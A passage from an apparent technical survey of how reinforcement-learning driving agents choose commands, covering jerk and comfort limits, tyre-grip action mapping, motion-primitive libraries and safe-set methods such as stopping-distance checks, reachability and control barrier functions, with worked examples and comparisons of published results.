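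1. It multiplies each jerk by the step length, 0.3 seconds, and by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25 that represents how responsive the vehicle is. It adds the results to the current accelerations.
2. It clips the longitudinal acceleration to between −5 and +2.5 m/s² and the lateral acceleration to between −4 and +4 m/s². The upper limit of 2.5 varies between vehicles, from about 1.7 to 3.75.
3. It computes the steering angle that produces this lateral acceleration, $\arctan(L\,a_{\text{lat}}/v^2)$. This is the steering limit from above with the requested acceleration in place of the maximum.
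4. It limits the steering angle to about 32 degrees and its rate of change to about 34 degrees per second, and recomputes the lateral acceleration if either limit applies.

The design largely avoids grid collapse because the lateral commands produce smaller steering angles at higher speeds. For an average vehicle driving straight, one lateral command adds 1.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration. With a 2.7-metre wheelbase, that means 1.9 degrees of steering at 10 m/s and 0.2 degrees at 30 m/s.

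The long time step also offsets some of the weakness of jerk commands. A single command of −15 m/s³ takes a coasting car to −4.5 m/s², close to its hardest braking. Another adjustment sets the acceleration to zero whenever it would change sign. Otherwise an agent would have to precisely cancel its accumulated acceleration to hold a steady speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that this adjustment made driving smoother. *TerraTransfer* (2026) reuses the 12 commands with a step of 0.1 seconds so that its cars can react sooner. Each command therefore changes the acceleration by only a third as much.

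Gigaflow enforces the acceleration limits in step 2, but comfort within those limits is a matter of reward. The penalty at each step is

$$R_{\text{comfort}} = -\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[|a_{\text{long}}|>3\big] + \mathbb{1}\big[|a_{\text{lat}}|>3\big] + \mathbb{1}\big[|j_{\text{long}}|>5 \ \text{or}\ |j_{\text{lat}}|>5\big]\Big),$$

where $j$ is jerk and each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ is random for each agent, between 0 and 0.1, and the agent observes it. Agents with a weight near zero drive with little concern for comfort, which exposes the others to rough traffic. After training, an engineer can choose the driving style by setting the weight.

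The penalty for hard braking is small compared with the penalty for a crash. With a mid-range weight of 0.05, an agent that brakes from 10 m/s to a standstill at 4.5 m/s² receives a total penalty of roughly 0.45. Hitting something at 10 m/s gives a penalty of 2.5 with a mid-range collision weight. An agent will therefore normally brake hard to avoid a collision, but the penalty discourages hard braking for lesser reasons.

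Gigaflow's results show that agents can drive skilfully with jerk commands. In simulated tests with cautious settings, its agents made 15 decisions a second and averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents. But training took a trillion agent steps, so we can infer little from it about how quickly agents learn to drive with jerk commands.

The feasible set is also only as accurate as the vehicle model. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow gives every road user the same bicycle dynamics, so a Gigaflow pedestrian moves like a very short car and can't step sideways. *SHRED* uses separate dynamics for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

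### A comfort limit recomputed at every step

Rothenhäusler and colleagues kept the more direct commands, acceleration and steering rate, and made the comfort limits strict. The limits come from earlier research on passengers' preferences and cap forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, and longitudinal and lateral jerk. An "aggressive" profile reflects the extremes of observed human driving, and a tighter "normal" profile reflects what seated passengers tolerate.

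Jerk limits can restrict a single step far more than acceleration limits do. Suppose a car is driving straight at 20 m/s and the lateral jerk limit is 5 m/s³. In a 0.1-second step, its lateral acceleration may change by 0.5 m/s², so the front wheels may turn by only 0.19 degrees. A lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s² would by itself allow 1.5 degrees.

The program computes the feasible commands in four stages:

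1. It combines the acceleration and jerk limits into a range for the next longitudinal acceleration and a range for the next lateral acceleration.
2. It applies the first range directly to the commanded acceleration. The second range involves both parts of the command, because lateral acceleration is the next speed multiplied by the next rate of turn. The feasible set therefore has curved edges.
3. It tests 17 steering rates, centred on the previous one. Each steering rate fixes the next rate of turn, so dividing the lateral range by that rate of turn gives the allowed speeds, and from them the allowed accelerations.
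4. It finds the largest rectangle of accelerations and steering rates that fits inside the feasible set. If the previous steering rate is still feasible, the rectangle must include it.

The rectangle leaves out some feasible commands near the curved edges, but it lets the program treat acceleration and steering rate separately, because any acceleration in the rectangle is feasible with any steering rate in it.

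The agent has a grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering rates, or 91 commands, and the study compares two ways of fitting it into the rectangle. Clipping moves each infeasible value to the nearest edge. Re-discretising spreads the whole grid over the rectangle again at every step. If the allowed steering rates run from $\ell$ to $h$ and the previous rate was $c$, the 13 options, numbered $i = -6$ to $6$, become

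$$\dot\delta_i = \begin{cases} c + \frac{i}{6}\,(h - c) & i \ge 0 \\[2pt] c + \frac{i}{6}\,(c - \ell) & i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The middle option repeats the previous steering rate if that rate is still feasible. For example, if the allowed range is −1 to +3 degrees per second and the previous rate was 0, the agent has six options above 0 at intervals of 0.5 and six below at intervals of about 0.17. A fixed grid with 5-degree intervals would give it only −1, 0 and +3.

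Re-discretising also has a disadvantage, because the same option stands for different physical commands at different moments. Both types of agent therefore observe the edges of the rectangle and the previous command. Because their observations are identical, the comparison isolates the effect of the grid.

### What the comfort limits cost

The researchers trained the agents with PPO for 2 billion steps on 80,000 recorded traffic scenarios, and repeated each training run with three random seeds. They then tested the agents on 10,000 new scenarios of up to 9.1 seconds each, with the policy controlling all the vehicles in a scene.

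| Limits | Commands | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acceleration and steering rate | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| None | Acceleration and steering angle | 98.79% | 0.49% | 0.27% |
| Acceleration only | Jerk | 97.68% | 1.16% | 0.53% |
| Aggressive | Jerk, reduced fixed grid | 96.39% | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Aggressive | Clipped grid | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive | Re-discretised grid | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
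| Normal | Jerk, reduced fixed grid | 92.32% | 2.39% | 1.27% |
| Normal | Clipped grid | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal | Re-discretised grid | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Commanding the steering rate instead of the angle made no measurable difference to these scores. Agents that commanded jerk did worse, which fits the argument about credit assignment. However, the first jerk agent also had acceleration limits that the two agents above it lacked, and these may have caused some of its extra collisions.

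With the aggressive limits, the re-discretised agent collided 3.4 times as often as the unrestricted one and left the road nearly three times as often. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the performance loss as small because goal completion falls by less than two percentage points. The simulator removes a car when it crashes, leaves the road or reaches its goal, so each car can have only one of these outcomes. Increases in crashes and road departures account for about 1.6 of the 1.85 points lost in goal completion. Given the length of the scenarios, a collision rate of 1.65% means that a car crashes at least once for every nine minutes of driving, compared with once for about every 32 minutes without limits, and neither rate is close to acceptable on a road.

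The better argument for limiting commands is that the unrestricted score depends on evasions no driver would attempt. At worst, the jerk was about 46 times the limit for aggressive driving, which real brakes and steering could hardly produce. If a real vehicle could not make those evasions, the collisions they prevented should count in the score, and the restricted agents' results show more accurately how well the policy drives.

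This is persuasive for the extreme jerks but less so for the accelerations. The worst acceleration was 93% above its limit, which tyres with good grip might still deliver. Comfort limits rule out some emergency stops that a real car can make and that its passengers would want. The study doesn't include an agent confined only by physical limits, which would probably have a collision rate between 0.48% and 1.65%. Without one, we can't tell how much of the rise in collisions comes from removing impossible manoeuvres and how much from banning useful ones.

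Rothenhäusler and colleagues also argue that the limits rarely restrict the agent. That is hard to reconcile with the unrestricted agents, which exceeded the limits on more than a quarter of their steps. The re-discretised agent spent about 74% of its steps with longitudinal acceleration between the normal and aggressive limits. They reasonably take this as evidence that the agent didn't become overly cautious, but it also suggests that the agent often needed most of the available range. They note that a designer can choose a looser profile.

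The normal profile lowers goal completion by another four points, mostly for a different reason. Collisions and road departures account for only about one point. The other three come from cars that neither crashed nor reached their goals, presumably because gentler acceleration left them short when the scenario ended.

Grid collapse mattered little in these tests. Under the aggressive profile, re-discretising raised goal completion by 0.12 points and lowered collisions by 0.03 points compared with clipping, and the collision difference is no larger than the variation between seeds. Under the normal profile, the clipped agent had fewer collisions (2.12% against 2.27%). Clipping may do so well because an agent deciding ten times a second can approximate intermediate values by alternating between the extremes and the middle. Averages can also hide the cases where fine steering matters most.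 In a hand-made slalom, the re-discretised agent reached its goals while the jerk agent with the reduced grid did not, but this was only one scene. The table supports limiting commands to the current feasible range far more clearly than it supports any particular arrangement of the grid within that range.

### Tyre grip at the limit

A racing driver has no use for comfort limits and wants all of the available grip. Braking and cornering then compete, because the tyres have to supply both forces. The friction circle expresses this as

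$$\sqrt{a_{\text{long}}^2 + a_{\text{lat}}^2} \le \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 1.15$ the total is 11.3 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 20 m/s uses 8 m/s² for cornering and has about 8 left for braking. At 23 m/s it uses 10.6 and has only 3.9 left. A separate limit on each acceleration would miss this, because it would allow full braking and full cornering together.

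Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, built the friction circle into the commands of a simulated electric saloon car. The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for motor or brakes and one for steering speed. If the command would exceed the available grip, the program scales both numbers down by the same factor until the command just fits.

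No simple formula gives the arrow's maximum length for a given speed, steering angle and direction, so the researchers computed a table in advance. For each combination of 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 directions, a program lengthened the arrow until the vehicle model exceeded its grip. During driving, the controller interpolates between the table's 8 million entries, and the whole correction takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

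They compared this with agents that received a penalty of 100 for exceeding the grip limit. One pair of agents used PPO, and the other used TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single command, to which random noise is added during training. Each agent trained ten times on a simple five-corner track.

| Training method | Best lap | Episodes per run ended by exceeding the grip limit |
|---|---|---|
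| TD3 with penalty | 47.28 s | 252 |
| TD3 with shortened commands | 36.94 s | 0 |
| PPO with penalty | 39.67 s | 304 |
| PPO with shortened commands | 37.76 s | 0 |

The restriction made the racing car faster, but in the comfort study it made driving worse. The results differ mainly because the restricted agents were compared with different alternatives. In the comfort study, the unrestricted agents were free to exceed the comfort limits and gained from doing so. Both groups of racing agents faced the same grip limit, but the penalty made it risky for one group to approach that limit. The penalised TD3 agent braked continuously in corners and stayed well below the available grip. The agent with shortened commands could request too much without being penalised, and its acceleration in corners stayed close to the maximum.

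The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because the lookup table and the simulator use the same vehicle model. That model assumes a flat track with uniform grip and leaves out weight shifting between the wheels. A car can also stay within the grip limit and still leave the track. The restricted TD3 agent eventually completed two clean laps in 90% of tests, but the restricted PPO agent did so in fewer than half.

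The trained policy came to rely on the correction. In some corners it output full throttle, and the table reduced the command to what the tyres could support. Many different outputs then produce the same executed command, much as in a clipped grid, whereas action mapping in its general form maps each output to a different permitted command. An engineer can exploit this reliance when grip falls, for instance on a wet track, by lowering the limit without retraining the policy. On a harder track, Wang and colleagues lowered the limit from 1.15 g to 1.0 g and left the policy unchanged. The car stayed within the new limit and took the corners more slowly. They caution that the old policy is then no longer close to optimal and may fail to finish a lap if grip drops much further.

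### Stability as a cost

Leng and colleagues use a stability envelope to set a similar limit, but they penalize the agent for leaving the envelope instead of holding it inside. The envelope bounds the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns, and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going. Lateral acceleration is roughly speed times yaw rate, so grip limits the yaw rate to $\mu g / v$. If grip allows about 10 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the limit is 0.5 radians per second at 20 m/s and 0.25 at 40 m/s. The penalty starts before the car reaches the boundary if it is approaching too quickly, and the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty's weight.

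On the training track, adding these costs cut the rate of sideslip violations by about half and the rate of yaw violations by about 10%. The average lap time rose from 46.1 to 53.9 seconds.

The faster lap may not be realistic, because their simulator models a tyre's sideways force as proportional to its slip angle. A real tyre's force levels off as the slip angle grows, so an agent that ignores the envelope may be cornering on grip that wouldn't exist on a real track. The impossible evasions in the comfort study have the same problem. A simpler Lagrangian agent in their comparison had far fewer violations than either version but took 104.6 seconds per lap. Since the yaw limit loosens as speed falls, an agent can satisfy it by driving slowly.

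Some physical limits are hard to impose strictly because every available option carries a risk. In *Navigating Potholes*, Wang, Piersall and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose a speed and lane position when a pothole lies ahead, with the load on the wheel as part of the reward. Where the car couldn't steer around the hole, the load stayed within the wheel's structural limit in only 46.7% of cases. But the rear-end collision rate was 1.7%, compared with 13.3% for a baseline. A strict limit on wheel load could force the car to brake hard in front of following traffic, so accepting a damaged wheel is sometimes safer.

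## Choosing among whole manoeuvres instead of single commands

Even when every command is feasible, an agent can combine them badly. Early in training, its random steering mostly cancels out, so it almost never completes a lane change, which takes several seconds of consistent steering. The agent can instead choose among motion primitives, which are short trajectories that an engineer has computed in advance from a vehicle model, such as slowing to 10 km/h while turning left. If the model is accurate, the car can drive every primitive from start to finish. The agent then decides once per primitive instead of at every time step.

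### Building the library

The method works because a car on flat ground with even grip responds to its controls in the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces. An engineer can compute each piece of motion once, and the planner can then shift and rotate it to match the car's position and heading.

Schneider, Pedrosa and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Primitives as the Action Space of Deep Q-Learning for Planning*, use two kinds of piece. A trim holds speed and steering angle constant, so the car follows a straight line or an arc. A manoeuvre takes the car from one trim to another. They build the library as follows:

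1. They choose a few combinations of speed and steering angle to serve as trims.
2. For each pair of trims they want to connect, they let speed and steering angle follow cubic curves from the old values to the new ones.
3. They run these curves through a vehicle model and store the resulting path. Their model is a more detailed relative of the bicycle model that lets the tyres slip.
4. They record the library as a graph, with trims as points and manoeuvres as arrows between them.

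A cubic curve that starts and ends with zero slope takes the speed from $v_a$ to $v_b$ in $T$ seconds:

$$v(t) = v_a + (v_b - v_a)\left(3\tfrac{t^2}{T^2} - 2\tfrac{t^3}{T^3}\right)$$

Its acceleration peaks halfway, at $1.5\,(v_b - v_a)/T$. Speeding up from 20 to 30 km/h in one second therefore peaks at about 4.2 m/s². If that is too high, the designer can increase $T$.

To join two pieces, the planner moves the start of the second to the end of the first. If the first ends at $(x_1, y_1)$ with heading $\psi_1$, and the second by itself ends at $(x_2, y_2)$ with heading $\psi_2$, the car finishes at

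$$\big(x_1 + x_2\cos\psi_1 - y_2\sin\psi_1,\;\; y_1 + x_2\sin\psi_1 + y_2\cos\psi_1\big)$$

with heading $\psi_1 + \psi_2$. Shifting and rotating can't fix a mismatch in speed or steering angle, so these must already agree where the pieces meet. The graph takes care of this, because each manoeuvre starts with the speed and steering angle of the trim before it.

The cubic above also returns the acceleration to zero at every join, which is restrictive. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kicki, Tateo and colleagues, 2024) uses B-splines for robot arms. These are smooth curves whose end coefficients can fix position, velocity and acceleration, so they can join smoothly even where the acceleration isn't zero.

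### Selecting a piece with deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,m)$, the expected return after choosing manoeuvre $m$ in state $s$. It needs no separate policy network, because the agent simply picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate or, with a probability that shrinks over training, a random one.
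2. The simulator runs the manoeuvre and then half a second of the trim it leads to. The episode ends if any part of the car leaves the road.
3. The program stores the state, the manoeuvre, the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$.
4. It draws stored examples at random and moves each estimate towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{m' \text{ valid in } s'} Q_{\text{old}}(s', m'),$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy of the network that keeps the targets steady.

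Most manoeuvres are unavailable from most trims. The smallest library has three trims, and its network has 15 outputs, one for each combination of speed change and steering change. When the car is driving straight at 20 km/h, only three of the 15 are valid: slow down and turn left, slow down and turn right, or carry on. The program masks the rest by setting their values to minus infinity. It must do this both when choosing a manoeuvre and when computing the learning target. Otherwise the highest estimate in $s'$ might belong to a manoeuvre that is unavailable there, and the agent could never correct that estimate by trying the manoeuvre.

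Schneider and colleagues tested libraries of 3, 5, 10 and 19 trims on a simulated road network with no other traffic. They compared the agents with A*, a standard search through sequences of pieces, and gave the search ten seconds per problem. Agents with at least five trims reached the easier of two destinations from nearly every starting point, while the search regularly ran out of time. The agents took 17.7 milliseconds on average to plan, compared with 0.98 seconds for the searches that succeeded. These times exclude training, which the researchers repeated for each destination and library and would have to repeat for a new road layout.

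For the harder destination, the agent with 10 trims did best and the one with 19 did worse, presumably because it had more options to learn about. Training was also sensitive to the discount factor. The agent received a reward of 100 for arriving and nothing otherwise, so with a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one decision later reduced the reward's value only from 100 to 99. At that setting the agent put off arriving, probably because small errors in its estimates outweighed the difference.

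### Ten decisions instead of a hundred

In a 10-second drive, an agent that chooses a command every 0.1 seconds makes 100 decisions, while one that chooses a manoeuvre every second makes only 10. If the drive ends in a crash, the second agent has to work out which of 10 choices caused it, rather than which of 100. The target above passes information about a reward back by one decision per update, so the crash takes at least 10 updates to affect the estimate for the first decision, rather than at least 100.

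Choosing whole manoeuvres also improves exploration. An agent that picks left or right at random every tenth of a second steers left for a whole second about once in 1,000 attempts, while an agent that picks once a second does so half the time.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving using Task-Agnostic and Ego-Centric Motion Skills*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of making fewer decisions from the effect of better-shaped trajectories. They combined sampled paths with sampled speed profiles, cut the results into short pieces and removed near-duplicates. They then trained a network to compress each piece into five numbers. The agent picks five numbers, and a decoder turns them into ten commands, which the car executes before the agent chooses again.

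In simulated traffic at an intersection and on a highway, this agent reached its destination in over 90% of attempts after about 10,000 training updates. On a roundabout, it levelled off at nearly 80%. PPO and SAC agents that chose single commands stayed below 50% over the same training. A version that chose one-step pieces did worst, with almost no successes on the highway and the roundabout. A SAC agent that held each command for ten steps eventually did fairly well, but it needed several times as many updates and its results fluctuated. Much of the final gain therefore seems to come from deciding less often, while the shape of the trajectories mainly makes learning faster and steadier.

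A finite library also allows the program to score every option instead of sampling one. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a camera-based policy to choose among 16,384 four-second trajectories. Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, they could replace the sampled policy gradient with an exact sum over the library:

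$$\sum_{a} \Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\Psi$ is a rule-based score for safety, progress and comfort, adjusted to penalise abrupt changes of plan. On a test where human drivers score 90.3, this method scored 85.3, compared with 75.0 for ordinary sampling. It works because a program can score each trajectory in a recorded scene without driving it. Each choice is then an isolated decision, so the agent gets no direct training in how one choice affects the next. In a simulator where its choices affected what happened next, the agent completed only about 42% of its routes on average, slightly more than the best competing method.

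### When another car brakes halfway through

Suppose a car is following another at 20 m/s and has just begun a one-second manoeuvre at constant speed. Half a second later, the car ahead brakes. If the agent must finish the manoeuvre, its car travels another 10 metres before it can respond. With an agent that decides every 0.1 seconds, the car would travel at most 2 metres. Training with long manoeuvres should teach the agent to keep a larger gap, but that makes every drive take longer to guard against a rare event.

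The simplest remedy is to follow only the beginning of each trajectory. In *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a policy chooses among 8,192 four-second trajectories, but during reinforcement learning it chooses again every half second. The simulator could have supported ten decisions a second, but the researchers chose two, partly to make credit assignment easier and partly because rendering the camera images takes a lot of computation.

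The controller can also check at every time step whether to continue. *Select before Act* (2025) distinguishes methods that commit to a fixed number of repetitions from those that decide at each step whether to repeat the last command, and notes that the latter handle emergencies better. Interrupting a motion primitive is harder than interrupting a repeated command, because the car's speed and steering angle halfway through a manoeuvre may not match any trim, in which case no piece in the library can start there. The designer then needs extra braking pieces that start from intermediate states, or a fallback manoeuvre computed on the spot.

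Interruptions also change the learning target, because the pieces now vary in length. If a piece runs for $k$ time steps before it ends or the controller cuts it short, the target becomes

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \max_{m'} Q_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k}, m').$$

Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed length of ten steps and left interruptions to future work.

How often a car needs to decide depends on the task. In *TARC* (2025), the policy chooses how long to hold each command. A radio-controlled car learned to drift into a parking space with only 4 to 10 decisions a second, but it did not have to react to a vehicle braking in front of it. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) slowed several controllers from about 31 decisions a second to about 8. The paper's method, which plans feasible trajectory segments, kept most of its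 performance, while the others lost more.

### Motions that aren't in the library

An agent can't make a movement that the library lacks, however much it trains. Lim and colleagues built their library from recorded driving, and they acknowledge that it can't produce tight U-turns or turns that require reversing. The library also has fewer suitable trajectories for rare situations.

Enlarging the library helps only up to a point. When Li and colleagues doubled theirs from 8,192 to 16,384 trajectories, the score on ordinary scenes rose from 84.6 to 85.3 with one image network and from 84.6 to 86.2 with another. On synthetic difficult scenes, the scores fell from 57.4 to 57.1 and from 55.9 to 50.5, respectively. Together with the weaker results for 19 trims, this suggests that a larger library gives the agent more ways to choose badly in situations unlike its training.

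*SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds a large library from a small set of stored parts by keeping paths and speed profiles separate and combining every path with every profile. A thousand paths and a hundred profiles would give 100,000 trajectories. But a car that can drive a tight bend slowly can't necessarily drive it with the fastest profile, so the combinations still need a feasibility check. *GRAVA* (2026) replaces the fixed library with four adjustable types of manoeuvre: stop, crawl, curve and cruise. A model that processes images and text picks the type and its parameters, and a fixed geometric rule turns them into a trajectory.

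### Candidates from a model of human driving

The library can also change with the situation. In Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues' *CIMRL* (2024), a model trained on human driving proposes a new set of trajectories at each decision, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. The agent only has to learn which of several plausible trajectories leads to the best outcome, without also having to discover what normal driving looks like.

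The system learns two values for each candidate $\tau$. $Q_{\text{task}}$ estimates future progress and $Q_{\text{risk}}$ estimates future harm, such as collisions. In simplified form, it selects

$$\tau^* = \begin{cases} \text{the candidate with the highest } Q_{\text{task}} \text{ among those with } Q_{\text{risk}} \le \varepsilon, & \text{if there are any} \\ \text{the candidate with the lowest } Q_{\text{risk}}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

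The threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to a learned estimate, so a candidate that should be rejected can pass if the estimate is wrong. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) uses a similar learned check on much shorter pieces of motion. When the check rejects a piece, the planner proposes another, taking into account the pieces already rejected.

Booher and colleagues tested their system on recorded traffic scenarios, with two decisions a second for every method.

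| Method | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driving model alone, most probable trajectory | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| SAC, without candidate trajectories | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 16.8% | 21.7% |

Using reinforcement learning to choose among the human-driving model's candidates cut collisions by more than half. Compared with SAC at the same decision rate, the candidates and the risk estimate together lowered collisions by only 1.3 percentage points. CIMRL also left the road more often than the model that supplied its candidates. Booher and colleagues explain that errors in the car's heading build up and rotate the model's proposed destinations off the road. This accounts for the high off-road rate, but not for why CIMRL's rate is higher than the model's.

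In tests on data from the company Nuro, CIMRL's performance depended heavily on the candidate plans. With the human-driving model set to 100 on both measures, where lower is better, CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. Adding backup plans from hand-written rules lowered the score for getting stuck to 17 but raised the collision score to 88. The extra plans gave the agent a way out of situations where the model had proposed nothing useful, but they also gave it more to explore. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. Nuro has since run such policies on public roads, but the study includes no results from those drives.

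### A learned policy inside a search planner

POLAMP, Angulo and colleagues' planner for a car-like robot in parking areas, reverses the roles. A conventional search decides which intermediate positions to try, and a policy trained with PPO drives from one to the next by choosing accelerations and steering rates. The policy steers around the obstacles it observes on each segment instead of following a path from a fixed library.

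This also keeps the training tasks short. Each covered only 15 to 30 metres, and the search handles longer routes. Training began in an empty area, then added fixed obstacles and finally one moving obstacle that was likely to cross the robot's path. After about 300 million steps, the agent's reward was roughly 30, compared with 13 for an agent that started with the moving obstacle.

POLAMP solved every task on two car-park maps that it had not trained on. A planner with a conventional steering rule solved 62.5% of the tasks on one map and 31% on the other, and it tried about 13 and 34 times as many samples as POLAMP. The running times were still nearly equal, because each POLAMP segment takes more computation.

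With up to 50 moving obstacles, POLAMP still succeeded in more than 92% of tests. A search that used fixed primitives also passed 92%, but it needed more samples. Both results depend on the generous assumption that the planner knows every obstacle's future path in advance, so no obstacle can brake unexpectedly halfway through a segment.

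## Working out which commands are safe in traffic

Other drivers may brake or turn unexpectedly, so a car's commands have to remain safe across everything those drivers might reasonably do. A command can also be harmless now and still make a crash unavoidable a few seconds later. For both reasons, the verified safe set is harder to compute than the feasible set.

### Two cars in one lane

Suppose one car follows another with a 20-metre gap, both at 20 m/s. The lead car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², can guarantee braking at 6 m/s², and holds each command for half a second.

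A check that covered only the next half-second would allow every command. Even if the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap after that half-second is still 18.6 metres, but the follower is travelling at 21.5 m/s and the lead car at 16 m/s. If both then brake as hard as they can, the follower hits the stopped lead car at about 6.8 m/s (25 km/h), and no later command could have prevented it.

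A better check compares where the two cars would stop. The lead car needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop, so the follower has 20 + 25 = 45 metres available. It drives for half a second at acceleration $a$ and then brakes at 6 m/s² from its new speed, which gives the condition

$$\underbrace{20(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(0.5)^2}_{\text{holding the command}} + \underbrace{\frac{(20 + 0.5a)^2}{2 \times 6}}_{\text{braking to a stop}} \le 45.$$

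This simplifies to $a^2 + 86a - 80 \le 0$, so $a$ can be at most about 0.92 m/s². The range of −6 to 3 shrinks to −6 to 0.92. Comparing the stopping points is enough here because the lead car brakes harder, so the follower is faster throughout and the gap is smallest when both have stopped.

If the follower chooses 0.92 and the lead car brakes fully during that half-second, only full braking passes the next check. If the lead car holds its speed instead, the next safe range is −6 to −0.13. Either way, the follower still has a safe command.

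### Why another safe command always remains

This is the rule that Krasowski and colleagues set for any safety check in their survey. Every state $s'$ that could follow a cleared command must be free of violations and have a cleared command of its own:

$$s' \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{A}_{\text{ver}}(s') \neq \emptyset$$

Safety for the whole drive then follows by induction, because each cleared command before the last leads to a safe state where another cleared command is available. The final state only has to be safe, since no command follows it.

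The rule defines a cleared command in terms of later cleared commands, so a program needs a way to stop looking ahead. Trying every combination is infeasible, because five vehicles with three possible commands each have about $7 \times 10^{23}$ combinations over ten time steps.

A fallback manoeuvre ensures that the car will also have a cleared command at the next step. The program checks each command together with a fixed plan to follow it, such as full braking, that ends in a state where the car can safely remain. If the whole sequence is safe, the first command of the fallback is already cleared for the next state. At the next step, the program looks for a new command with a new fallback. If it finds none, the car carries out the fallback it has already verified. In normal driving, the program replaces the fallback before the braking starts, so passengers rarely experience the braking.

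A weak fallback makes the verified safe set smaller. If the follower above could guarantee braking of only 3 m/s², it would need 67 metres to stop but would have only 45, so the 20-metre gap would be unsafe. Braking is not always the best fallback, since a car halfway across a junction may be safer if it drives on.

### Reachable sets, invariant sets and barrier functions

The stopping-distance formula covers two cars in a lane. Several methods extend the idea to more vehicles and more complicated motion.

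| Method | Inputs | Output | Computation | Source of caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based prediction | Current positions and speeds, acceleration limits, road map, traffic rules | The region each vehicle could occupy in each time interval | During driving; cost grows polynomially with the number of state variables for most types of set | The regions are overestimates and grow with time |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A joint model of the car and the other vehicle, limits on both, a definition of a crash | A score for every state, negative if the worst case ends in a crash | Mostly in advance; cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables | The other driver is an opponent |
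| Control-invariant set | A vehicle model, bounds on disturbances, forbidden states | States from which the car can always stay within the set | Often heavy in advance, then a quick check | The computed set is usually smaller than the largest possible one |
| Control barrier function | A safety margin, a vehicle model, a limit on how fast the margin may shrink | An inequality that the command must satisfy | A small optimisation at each step, but a valid margin is hard to find | A strict limit on shrinkage, worst-case assumptions about others |

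A reachable set contains every state that a vehicle could get to. Exact reachable sets are impossible to compute for most realistic vehicle models, so set-based prediction uses larger regions that are certain to contain them. If a car at 20 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its possible positions span 8 metres after one second and 32 metres after two. In dense traffic, these regions soon leave little free road.

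Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a crash. It treats the encounter as a game in which the car tries to keep its distance and the other driver tries to reduce it, and it computes the smallest distance that results. Many forward predictions fix the vehicles' motions in advance, but this method accounts for how the other driver could respond as the situation develops. The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has $10^8$ points for four variables and $10^{12}$ for six. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

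A control-invariant set is a set of states that the car can always choose to stay in. The stopping-distance condition defines one. If the follower brakes fully, its stopping point doesn't move, and the lead car can't stop short of its worst-case point, so a follower that starts inside the set can stay there. For more complex vehicles, a program has to compute the set numerically. Moving traffic makes this harder because the set changes with it. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to build a changing set into predictive control, which plans a whole sequence of commands, and still preserve the induction argument.

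A control barrier function turns a safe set into a limit on the present command. It is a safety margin $h(s)$ that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the command must satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left.

In the two-car example, a suitable margin is the distance that would remain between the cars if both braked fully now. With gap $g$, follower speed $v_f$ and lead speed $v_l$, this is

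$$h = g + \frac{v_l^2}{2 \times 8} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 11.7 \text{ metres}.$$

If the lead car brakes fully, $\dot h = -v_f(1 + a/6)$, so the condition becomes $a \le 3.5\gamma - 6$. With $\gamma = 1$, the follower must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. With $\gamma = 2$, it may accelerate at up to 1.0 m/s².

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, derives an upper limit for $\gamma$ of one divided by the time step, which gives a limit of 2 here. Even that is slightly too high, since it allows 1.0 instead of 0.92, which in the worst case leaves the follower 15 centimetres too little room to stop. The error arises because the derivation assumes that the margin shrinks at a constant rate during the step. Wang suggests reachability analysis for finding a more precise limit.

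### Crashes that other drivers cause

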